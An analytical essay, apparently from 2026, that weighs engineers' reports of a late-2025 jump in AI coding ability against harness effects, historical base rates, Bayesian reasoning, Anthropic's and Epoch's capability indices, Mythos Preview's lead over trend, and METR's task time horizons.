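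The harness affected scores even more than the months between models did. Astra scored 99.9% in what ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter harness, against 62.7% in the Standard one. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard one.

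OpenAI had found the same thing with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew past 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

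OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figures, but its complaint is reasonable, since customers use the model with these features on. ARC Prize also has reasonable grounds for using a common, minimal harness. It allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass under those conditions. The two numbers therefore measure different things. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, says that the July model, Opus 5, also reaches 99.95% with its product. If this vendor's claim is correct, most of the apparent leap between July and September had little to do with a better model.

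### What else changed that winter

The engineers who switched to Opus 4.5 had no Standard harness to go back to, so they couldn't make this comparison. Earlier models may already have been capable of some of the improvement they felt. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* is named for this idea that the tools could already do much more than people had learned to get out of them. It reproduces a comment by Boris Cherny, who says that new colleagues and recent graduates often use the model best because they have no "legacy memories" of what older models failed at. If he is right, experienced engineers were late to notice earlier gains, and then noticed several at once.

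The holiday was a good time to notice them because people had free time, as *November Inflection* mentions, and could use AI more. Anthropic's *Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion* (2025) doubled the limits for individual Pro and Max subscribers from 25 to 31 December, including in Claude Code. OpenAI doubled the limits on Codex, its coding agent, until 1 January, according to Geo News' *AI coding assistant Codex and Claude's usage limits increased amid Christmas holiday*. Anthropic's offer excluded company accounts, so it favoured personal projects, where nobody has to review the code or keep an old system running.

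A person who tries the tools only occasionally will also see jumps in a steady trend. Willison, in *15 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”*, quotes Chris Ashworth, who runs the company behind QLab, software that controls light and sound in theatres. Ashworth says that for two years he found AI coding useless whenever he "checked in on it". When he checked again in January 2026, he found it "astonishing". In a few days he built a lighting application for an audience of three people, which he could never have justified writing by hand. His surprise reflects all the progress since he had last checked, and he doesn't say when that was.

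Extra free time and selective posting reinforce each other. Suppose an agent finishes a week's work in an afternoon once in every 50 attempts. If 10,000 engineers each try it once in an ordinary week, that produces 200 remarkable stories. If 30,000 try it during the holiday, there are 600, even though the agent hasn't changed. No reader sees all 600, and the other 29,400 attempts rarely become popular posts.

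Even careful accounts lose their qualifications as people repeat them. Paul Ford, a writer who used to run a software consultancy, wrote in the *New York Times* that he would once have charged $350,000 for a data project that he now did himself for a friend. He also wrote that such results come "when the stars align and my prompts work out", but readers remember the price more easily than this condition. The $350,000 is also an estimate of what a client would have paid for a full professional team, with testing and maintenance.

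By late February, Willison was introducing one such account as "another in the genre" of posts about coding agents getting good in November. Later writers could take a date and a storyline from earlier posts, so some of the apparent agreement about November probably comes from people fitting vaguer memories to the date they had read.

Selection also hides some favourable reports. Max Woolf, the programmer whose account Willison was introducing, had been sceptical of coding agents. He complained that nobody can publicly call the new models an order of magnitude better without sounding like a promoter looking for clicks. Some impressed engineers must have kept quiet for that reason, though it's hard to know how many. An employee who praises the company's product runs no such risk, and would probably have praised it anyway.

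### How often technologies jump

Judging what the reports add requires an estimate of how likely a jump was without them. Past technologies offer a rough guide. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at that rate. Since only 5 years passed, the discontinuity is 95 years.

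The researchers examined 38 trends, including bridge spans, explosives and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They found at least one jump of ten years or more in 53% of the trends. In 32%, they found one of over a hundred years that clearly broke with the earlier trend. They had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat these figures as a loose upper bound.

Those percentages cover long histories, but the question about Opus 4.5 concerns a single release, so a better comparison is the share of new data points that were large, clear jumps. That share averaged 1.4%. The study found about six times as many jumps when it counted every one of ten years or more, including the doubtful ones, which very roughly suggests a share of 9%.

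*A prior for technological discontinuities* avoids the biased selection by taking 50 technologies from a general list on Wikipedia. It finds "big" discontinuities in 12 of them, or 24%. Its guess is that about 10% of technologies have a discontinuity that AI Impacts would call large and robust. For AI the guess is 30%, spread over many years at about 2% a year, or roughly 0.2% a month. The essay says the AI figure is based on intuition.

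Neither study found much sign of jumps in AI itself. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in chess ratings between 1984 and 2018, or from AlexNet, the image-recognition system that made neural networks famous in 2012. But ten years is a very demanding standard for a field that now changes every few months. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) mentions that chess programs were four years ahead of their trend in 2008, and even a two-year jump would be major news today. Grace also points out that two trends are very few, and AI Impacts considers it an open question whether there will be a large jump on the way to AGI.

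A prior of 20% for a step change in late 2025 is therefore a judgement. It's defensible for a jump equal to six months or a year of progress at the previous rate, seems high for a decade's worth, and would be far too high for a century's worth.

Grace's history also contains a real threshold effect. Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919, when the first non-stop flight went about four times as fast as the best liner. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane had a top speed of around 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only about six years ahead of the ships, but it lacked the range to cross. Planes improved in speed and range for sixteen years without affecting the record. When they could finally fly the 1,600 miles or so, the record reflected all those years of extra speed at once. Anyone who had followed both the speed and the range of planes could have predicted the jump.

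One commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* argues that such analyses miss the point, because almost anything can look continuous with enough hindsight, and that the important question is whether the people affected had time to react. That is the right question for programmers worried about their jobs, since gradual progress that crosses a threshold can be as disruptive as a sudden jump. But the date of AGI depends on the rate of the underlying progress.

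Some evidence from the same history supports the engineers' inference. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one of those changes coincided with a discontinuity. Grace concludes that someone who sees a real jump should expect more fast progress, but warns that this was a quick observation and needs checking. So if AI capability did jump in late 2025, an acceleration is also more likely.

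### How far the reports should move an estimate

Bayes' rule shows how to combine a prior with new evidence. What matters is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it's false. Suppose a wave of enthusiastic reports was 90% likely if there was a real step change, and 60% likely if there was none, because a threshold effect, a better harness or the holiday could also have caused one. With the 20% prior, the chance of a step change becomes

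(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66, or about 27%.

All three inputs are illustrative, and the 60% chance of a wave without a step change matters most. If that chance were only 30%, the answer would be 43%, and if it were 80%, the answer would be 22%. The result therefore depends heavily on how often such waves happen anyway and hardly at all on whether the engineers are honest.

The same reports are much stronger evidence for a more modest claim, that agents had become clearly more useful to many engineers. For example, if that claim starts at 50%, and the wave of reports was 90% likely if the claim was true and 20% likely if it was false, its probability rises to 82%. People who accept the modest claim on good grounds often treat the step change as equally well supported.

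Counting each report as separate evidence can make the error much worse. The wave as a whole has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. Someone who read ten posts and gave each a ratio of 1.5 would multiply the ten ratios to get about 58 and end up 94% sure. That would be correct only if the ten posts were independent. If nine of the engineers wrote because they had read the first post, and would have done so whether or not it was right, the probability stays at 27%. Real posts are partly independent, because the engineers used the tools themselves, but they used the same models during the same holiday after reading many of the same people.

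When Astra came out, many outlets copied the same mistaken comparison of ARC-AGI-3 scores, and their repetition added no evidence for it. They compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the first score came from the Provider Adapter harness and the second from the Standard one. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a huge gain. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces the error and admits that TNW had repeated it too.

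An independent report that others can check counts for more. For example, a team might have run every new model on the same 100 tasks for two years, and the last four models might have solved 40, 45, 50 and then 70 of them. If such a result were four times as likely with a step change as without one, it would raise the 27% to 60%. Unlike a personal story, the team's record includes the failures and shows how big the earlier gains were.

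Some public records partly support these reports. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, made 1,658 recorded contributions to code in the year to March 2026. Willison points out that they were sparse until November and then increased sharply from December to February. The dates come from the hosting service, so they don't depend on Lütke's memory. In one project he had an agent run around 120 experiments on Liquid, a 20-year-old piece of Shopify software. The resulting changes made it 53% faster on its benchmarks, and anyone can run its 974 tests to check that it still works.

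That is good evidence that Lütke changed how he works and that an agent did something useful. It doesn't distinguish a step change from a threshold effect, since his record would look the same in both cases. The same is true of nearly all individual testimony, however honest, so the wave of reports should get a ratio closer to 1.5 than to 10.

### When users were right

Users' reports still deserve attention. In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation. By the end of the month there were so many that it investigated and found three separate bugs.

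The first bug, from 5 August, sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a different purpose. It affected only 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 until a routine change on 29 August made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their next messages were then likely to go there too. So some users had repeated problems while their colleagues noticed nothing. The other two bugs corrupted Claude's choice of words, and one occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

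Anthropic concedes that its own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from its mistakes. Users can therefore notice a real change before any benchmark shows it. Some complaints are much stronger evidence than others, though. People write "Claude feels worse this week" whether or not anything has changed. Thai script almost never appears in the middle of an English answer when everything works, so even one screenshot of it is very strong evidence of a fault.

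It happened again in spring 2026, but this time the models hadn't changed, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains. In March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium to make it respond faster, and users said it felt less intelligent. Later that month, Anthropic tried to make sessions that had been idle for over an hour resume faster, but a bug made the harness delete the model's earlier reasoning on every turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. In April, a new instruction to keep answers short lowered results on one evaluation by 3%.

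Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems". The most useful one came from Stella Laurenzo, a user who analysed 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from reading code first to editing it straight away. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms she described closely match the causes Anthropic found, though Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report.

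In both cases the users had noticed a real change, but their experience didn't show them its cause. A changed setting and a faulty harness made the model seem less intelligent in the spring, so a better setting and a better harness could just as easily have made a model seem more intelligent in November.

### What to ask of a report

The following questions do most of the work in deciding how much a given report should count.

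- Which model and harness did the person use before, and how long ago? Someone who skipped three releases is describing the sum of three gains.
- What changed apart from the model? The harness, the reasoning setting, the usage limits and the amount of free time can all make a difference.
- Does the old model fail the same task today? Willison's advice is to save tasks that current models can't do and try them on each new one. He would like AI companies to publish prompts that the last model failed and the new one passes.
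- How many attempts did it take, and what happened to the others?
- Who checked the result, and did anyone time the work? People can feel faster than they are.
- Would this person have written much the same thing if the models had only improved on trend?
- Did the person observe the change or read about it first?
- Is there a series of earlier results on the same tasks, long enough to show what a normal gain looks like?

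## Did Claude Mythos Preview break the trend in capability scores?

Claude models improved at a steady rate on Anthropic's capability index until April 2026, when Mythos Preview scored well above the trend. Capability indices place several years of models on a single scale, so they show what a normal gain looks like. Few engineers keep a record of their own tasks long enough to show this.

In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the existing trend would probably lead to something like AGI in three to four years, and that an acceleration could shorten that to one or two.

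### From test results to a single score

Models are rarely tested on the same set of benchmarks, and some benchmarks are much harder than others, so an average of percentages would favour a model tested only on easy ones. The ECI avoids this with item response theory, which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Examiners also use this method to compare candidates who sat different papers.

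Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a closely related index of mathematics questions. The probability of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the probability changes with ability. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The ECI uses whole benchmarks instead of individual questions, so a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

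Suppose there are two benchmarks, an easy one with difficulty 140 and a hard one with difficulty 160, and a is 0.2 for both. These are the scores to expect:

| Model's ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 88% | 12% |
| 155 | 95% | 27% |
| 160 | 98% | 50% |

In practice, Epoch works backward from the scores to find the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce them. A model tested only on the hard benchmark would get an ability of 155 if it scored 27%, and so would a model tested only on the easy benchmark if it scored 95%.

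The same table shows why the index is least precise for the best models. On the easy benchmark, models with abilities of 155 and 160 score only three percentage points apart, and a few wrongly marked questions could hide or create that gap. Hard benchmarks separate the best models much better, but there are few of them at any time.

Epoch sets the ECI's scale arbitrarily, by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model that scores 150 isn't 15% more capable than one that scores 130. Equal differences in score may not represent equal gains in capability either. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum essay about the vertical axes of such graphs, compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase as one from 85 to 100. A bend in the trend line can therefore come partly from the scale.

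### How Anthropic's index differs

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduced the AECI, the company's own version of Epoch's index. It uses the same method and covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data. But most of its several hundred benchmarks are internal to Anthropic, and only a few benchmarks and models connect the internal results to the public ones. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing AECI scores with Epoch's. Opus 4.6 scores 155.2 on Epoch's index and about 152.5 on Anthropic's, according to *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026.

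AECI scores also change from one system card to the next, because Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models and tests. Mythos Preview scored about 161 on the original chart and 158.91 in the June card for Mythos 5. In the card for Opus 4.8, which came between the two, Anthropic used only 11 evaluations for that model instead of the usual 25. On that smaller set, Mythos Preview scored 158.3 and Opus 4.7 scored 154.1.

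The gaps between models vary less than the models' scores. The Opus 4.7 card implies that Mythos Preview was about 4.5 points ahead of Opus 4.7, and on the smaller set the gap was 4.2. It's therefore safer to compare two models within one card than one model's scores across cards.

Anthropic estimates the error by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This measures how much the result depends on particular benchmarks in the collection, but not how it would change with a different collection. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain than those of earlier models.

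### Two lines and very few points

To look for a change of pace, Anthropic takes only the models that set a new Claude record, chooses one of them as a breakpoint, and fits one straight line to the period before it and another to the period after. Dividing the later slope by the earlier one gives the slope ratio. Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about the system card, gives the slopes from Anthropic's chart for two of them:

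| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slopes are almost identical, although the second covers the winter when many engineers reported a jump. So Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were close to the existing trend, and the index shows no step change at that time.

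This should considerably lower the estimated chance of a step change that winter, which was 27% under the illustrative figures used for the engineers' reports. If a line this straight was 90% likely without a step change and 20% likely with one, the estimate falls to about 8%. The 20% allows for improvements that the index's benchmarks don't test. These inputs are illustrative too, but a threshold effect explains both the engineers' astonishment and the straight line much more easily than a step change does.

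The later slopes differ because they depend on so few models. The slope after the Opus 4.6 breakpoint is fitted to only two, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which are 61 days apart. Using the Opus 4.5 breakpoint adds one more model and extends the period to 134 days.

The same jump can give different slope ratios depending on where the breakpoint is placed. In its system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic put the old trend at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. If we assume for simplicity that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were exactly on the trend line, Mythos Preview is 8.1 points higher than Opus 4.6, which is the 5.8-point jump plus the 2.3 points the old trend would have added in the 61 days between them. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the new slope is 48 points a year, or 3.6 times the old one. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the best line through the three models rises by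 29 points a year, or 2.1 times the old slope.

The timing of releases affects the ratio just as strongly. If Anthropic had announced a model 5.8 points above the line one month after Opus 4.6, the ratio would have been about 6. Measurement error also has a larger effect on the slope when the period is short. Anthropic's interval for Mythos Preview in the June card runs from 156.2 to 162.8, or roughly 3 points either way. An error of 3 points over 61 days changes the slope by 18 points a year, which is more than the old slope itself.

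Anthropic checked whether the ratio held up when it removed groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. These are sensible checks on whether Mythos Preview was unusual, but two points are too few to establish a trend. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the steeper slope would continue.

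### Four, five or nearly seven months ahead

Writers have described the jump in different units. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads a rise of about 8 points off the chart and calls it six months of progress. The same essay uses the ratio of 4.28 to get 8.6 months of progress in two. The Opus 4.7 card gives a height above the old line instead. To compare the three, it helps to subtract the two months that actually passed:

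| Reading | Rise since Opus 4.6 | Old slope | Months of progress in two | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points read off the chart | 8 | 15.7 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Slope ratio of 4.28 | 11.3 (implied) | 15.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| 5.8 points above the line | 8.1 | 13.6 | 7.1 | 5.1 |

The chart reading and the height above the line give practically the same rise. They differ by a month only because one uses a steeper old slope. The slope ratio doesn't match them, because a pace of 67.4 points a year over 61 days would require a rise of 11.3 points. The essay's author suspects an error in reading the chart. Another possible cause is that the fitted line doesn't pass exactly through Opus 4.6's score.

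Five months is the best of these estimates because it comes from Anthropic's figures and doesn't depend on a breakpoint. *How good is Mythos?* estimates a similar five to seven months from the AECI chart.

### Ahead of Anthropic's trend or everyone's?

Anthropic's chart contains only Claude models, so a faster rise in their scores could mean that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, not that the field was advancing faster. The technology writer Ramez Naam therefore converted the AECI scores to Epoch's scale and added other companies' models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Claude Mythos #3*, the result showed that Claude had long been well below OpenAI's models and had now moved narrowly ahead, with no acceleration in the field as a whole.

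Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disputed that this analysis was meaningful, and there are good reasons for caution. Naam had Claude do the conversion, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that the resulting score for Claude 3 Opus doesn't match the public one. A commenter on Todd's essay adds that the converted chart contains no new information about Mythos Preview, because Naam's score and Anthropic's come from the same data.

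*How good is Mythos?* offers a better test because it also uses benchmark results that Anthropic published. With Epoch's code and benchmarks, it gives Mythos Preview a score of 160.35, about one month ahead of the trend for all companies, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. The estimate rises to 161.5, or two months ahead, when the analysis replaces one doubtful programming benchmark with a better one and adds several others. Converting the AECI scores gives 161.

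The case against a break in the industry's trend therefore doesn't depend on Naam's chart. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend for Anthropic's models and one or two months ahead of the industry's. The difference suggests that Claude models had been three or four months behind the industry's trend on these tests.

Even a lead of one or two months may come from the choice of dates. The analysis dates other models from their general release but Mythos Preview from its announcement. The public couldn't use it then, but Anthropic's staff had had an early version since 24 February. Moving the date two months earlier or later changes the lead by two months, which could eliminate the industry lead but not Anthropic's five-month lead.

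Todd also mentions hearing that Anthropic fixed its scale by setting the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, instead of the original. If the newer version should have scored 133 and GPT-5 stayed at 150, the 17-point gap between them would stretch to 20, and a model that should have scored 159 would get 160.6. Such an error would inflate the newest models' scores relative to Epoch's. It wouldn't affect the slope ratio or the number of months ahead, because it would stretch both slopes equally. By July, Anthropic was using the original June 2024 Sonnet.

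Mowshowitz accepts the comparison with other companies but thinks Claude models should be compared with each other. Earlier Claude models scored below their rivals on the ECI because of particular weaknesses. Mythos Preview should share those weaknesses, so if it no longer trails its rivals, something has changed.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) identifies mathematics as one such weakness. Epoch calculates separate indices for programming and mathematics, and in most generations Claude did better in programming, and worse in mathematics, than its overall score would suggest. But the mathematics gap may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both have mathematics scores within one point of their overall scores. Anthropic could therefore also have caught up by improving Claude's mathematics.

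The comparison with earlier Claude models is more useful for predicting what Anthropic's next model will do. The date of AGI depends on the best model from any company, and compared with the previous best, the jump was small. Epoch's finding also helps explain why programmers think so highly of Claude. But Claude's advantage in programming has lasted through most generations, so it can't explain a sudden change in November 2025.

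### What later models showed

The next models after Mythos Preview were on the old trend. Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was only 1.0 point above it, which is less than a month of progress and within the margin of error. Opus 4.8 was also on the trend. If Mythos Preview had started a faster trend, these models should have been further above the old one. But both were smaller and cheaper than Mythos Preview, and neither set a new record, so they are weak evidence about how fast the most capable models are improving.

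Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are better tests. The following table starts from the 158.91 that Mythos Preview had in the June card and extends it at three different rates:

| Points a year after Mythos Preview | Mythos 5, 9 June | Opus 5, 24 July |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6 (old trend) | 161.3 | 162.9 |
| 28.8 | 163.9 | 167.4 |
| 67.4 | 170.5 | 178.9 |
| Score reported by Anthropic | 161.3 | 162.1 |
| 95% interval | 157.3–165.4 | 158.0–167.3 |

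The old rate predicts the scores of both Mythos 5 and Opus 5 almost exactly. The scores rule out a rate of 67.4. At a rate of 28.8, the prediction for Mythos 5 is within the interval and the one for Opus 5 is just outside it. The starting score is also uncertain, so these results make a moderate acceleration unlikely but don't rule it out.

Anthropic reads the result the same way in its card for Mythos 5, writing that the trend since Claude 3 Opus had continued, "simply shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump". This is a step change in the sense used earlier. If gains had been compounding, each new model would have been further above the old trend line than the last.

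Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend, by roughly 5 points if the earlier figures still apply, and it matched Mythos 5 at half the price of Fable 5. So Anthropic's cheaper models made a jump of similar size about three months after the expensive ones. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* describes it as the first Opus on the Mythos line. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a further change of slope, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

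### The acceleration came in 2024

There is good evidence that progress accelerated, but well before the engineers' reports. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score rose 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

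*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tests this more carefully. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures, from a single straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked the curve's predictions up to six months ahead, then added another data point and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a curve that fits past data closely only because it is flexible.

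Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On all three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. However, several other curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch can't give a precise rate of growth.

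The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and AI companies haven't trained them for such conditions. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

Epoch warns that its three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Progress in other work may not have sped up as much. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that the ECI and METR's measure could show the same bend because they share the flaw of using benchmarks that people choose with current models in mind.

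Epoch's best score has risen steadily since then. In September 2026, Epoch put the trend at 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of almost 16 points a year. The pace was about the same at the start and end of that period, which included Opus 4.5, the winter of enthusiastic posts and Mythos Preview. Engineers who say that progress is faster than it was in 2023 are right, but the indices don't support the claim that it sped up again in late 2025.

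### A larger jump in cybersecurity

A general index can hide a large gain in a single field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

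*How good is Mythos?* had found a lead of less than a month in cybersecurity and put GPT-5.5 level with Mythos Preview. Epoch explains most of the disagreement. Some of the early tests used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and both models came so near to solving several benchmarks that the scores couldn't distinguish them. Harder benchmarks came out later. Epoch's estimate deserves more weight, although its interval of 3 to 13 months leaves the size of the jump very uncertain.

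Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness in software. Anthropic reports that in one of its tests, Opus 4.7 produced a full working exploit in 1.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 70.8%. Epoch is much less sure that Mythos Preview improved as much at finding weaknesses. Companies using it reported far more weaknesses than before, but Anthropic had also made up to $100 million of usage available for the search. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, the model found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

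Anthropic's April claim of a "step-change" in this field is therefore well supported, at least for writing exploits. A jump in that skill doesn't show that models improved as suddenly at designing software or at the many other tasks AGI would have to do.

### What caused the jump

Todd considers four explanations: chance or catching up, an unusually large training run, general skills that keep improving faster, and AI help with the research. He finds the first two most plausible.

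Chance was a reasonable explanation when Mythos Preview was the only model above the trend line. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 have since reached similar scores, so a fluke in one model's results is no longer likely. All three scores could still be too high if the benchmarks happen to suit Anthropic's newer models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic trains its models with its internal benchmarks in mind. The estimate of one or two months from public tests has a weakness too, because it depends a good deal on a programming benchmark whose answers Mythos Preview may have partly memorized.

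The idea that the jump came from a larger model fits the evidence well. Todd notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as Opus, which suggests it is about five times as large. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had learned how to train a model of that size usefully. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, he cites as support that Opus 4.7, a smaller model released at almost the same time, stayed on the old trend line.

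Size would also explain the normal pace after April. A company that moves to a much larger model gets several months of progress early and can't repeat that until it can afford the next increase. Greenblatt guesses that training took about 10^27 calculations, which *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* finds is roughly in line with the industry's long-term trend. The run could still have been unusually large for Anthropic. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5 reached the same score more cheaply in July.

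Anthropic credits its own researchers with the advances it could identify. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that AI hadn't helped significantly. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic keeps the details secret, though it says it gave external reviewers more information. Human advances and a larger model could both have contributed, since somebody has to work out how to train the larger model well. Anthropic could also have applied better methods to the cheaper Opus line by July.

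AI assistance is the explanation that would matter most for forecasts, because it would mean that better models help build still better ones. Anthropic gives several arguments against it. Only older and weaker models were available to help with Mythos Preview, and making individual researchers faster doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Staff at first claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. On closer examination, the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and in some cases the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified.

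Anthropic concludes only that AI assistance has not doubled the pace of progress, which is the threshold in the company's safety policy. It has a reason to prefer this conclusion, since crossing the threshold would have consequences under the policy. Anthropic also says it is less confident in the conclusion than it was for any earlier model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the evidence on the question "extremely limited".

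The size of the jump also suggests that AI assistance wasn't the main cause. Todd estimates that AI help made overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. At that rate, a team makes 2.4 months of progress in two months, but Mythos Preview represented about seven months of progress. Even at double the usual pace, a five-month lead would take five months to build, and Opus 4.6 was still on the previous trend in February. AI assistance may have contributed a few weeks of the lead, but an effect that small can't be distinguished from measurement error in the published scores.

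## What does the length of tasks that models can complete show?

A capability index has no natural unit, so readers can't infer from a rise from 155 to 160 what new things a model can do. METR's time horizon is measured in hours, which makes it easier to picture but also easier to misread. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate programming, though they admit it has flaws.

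### From test results to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, which has four steps.

1. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the model. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. Where METR has no reliable time, an expert usually estimates one.
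2. METR runs the model on every task, typically six to eight times, and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% time horizon.

The curve is p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where t is the length of the task, σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch uses for its index, and h and β are fitted. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. With a larger β, success falls off more quickly as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

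For Opus 4.6, METR's corrected 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. These two points imply a β of roughly 0.6 and the following chances of success:

| Length of task | 1 min | 15 min | 1 h 10 min | 4 h | 12 h | 30 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 98% | 91% | 80% | 66% | 50% | 37% |

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, some of which the agent solves much more reliably than others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. An engineer who learns which tasks an agent solves reliably can therefore do much better than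 50% by choosing what to delegate.

### The measurements so far

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-measured 14 models. The first five rows of this table come from that round:

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min – 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min – 3 h 21 min |
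| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 41 min | 58 min – 2 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min – 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 h – 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 h | – |

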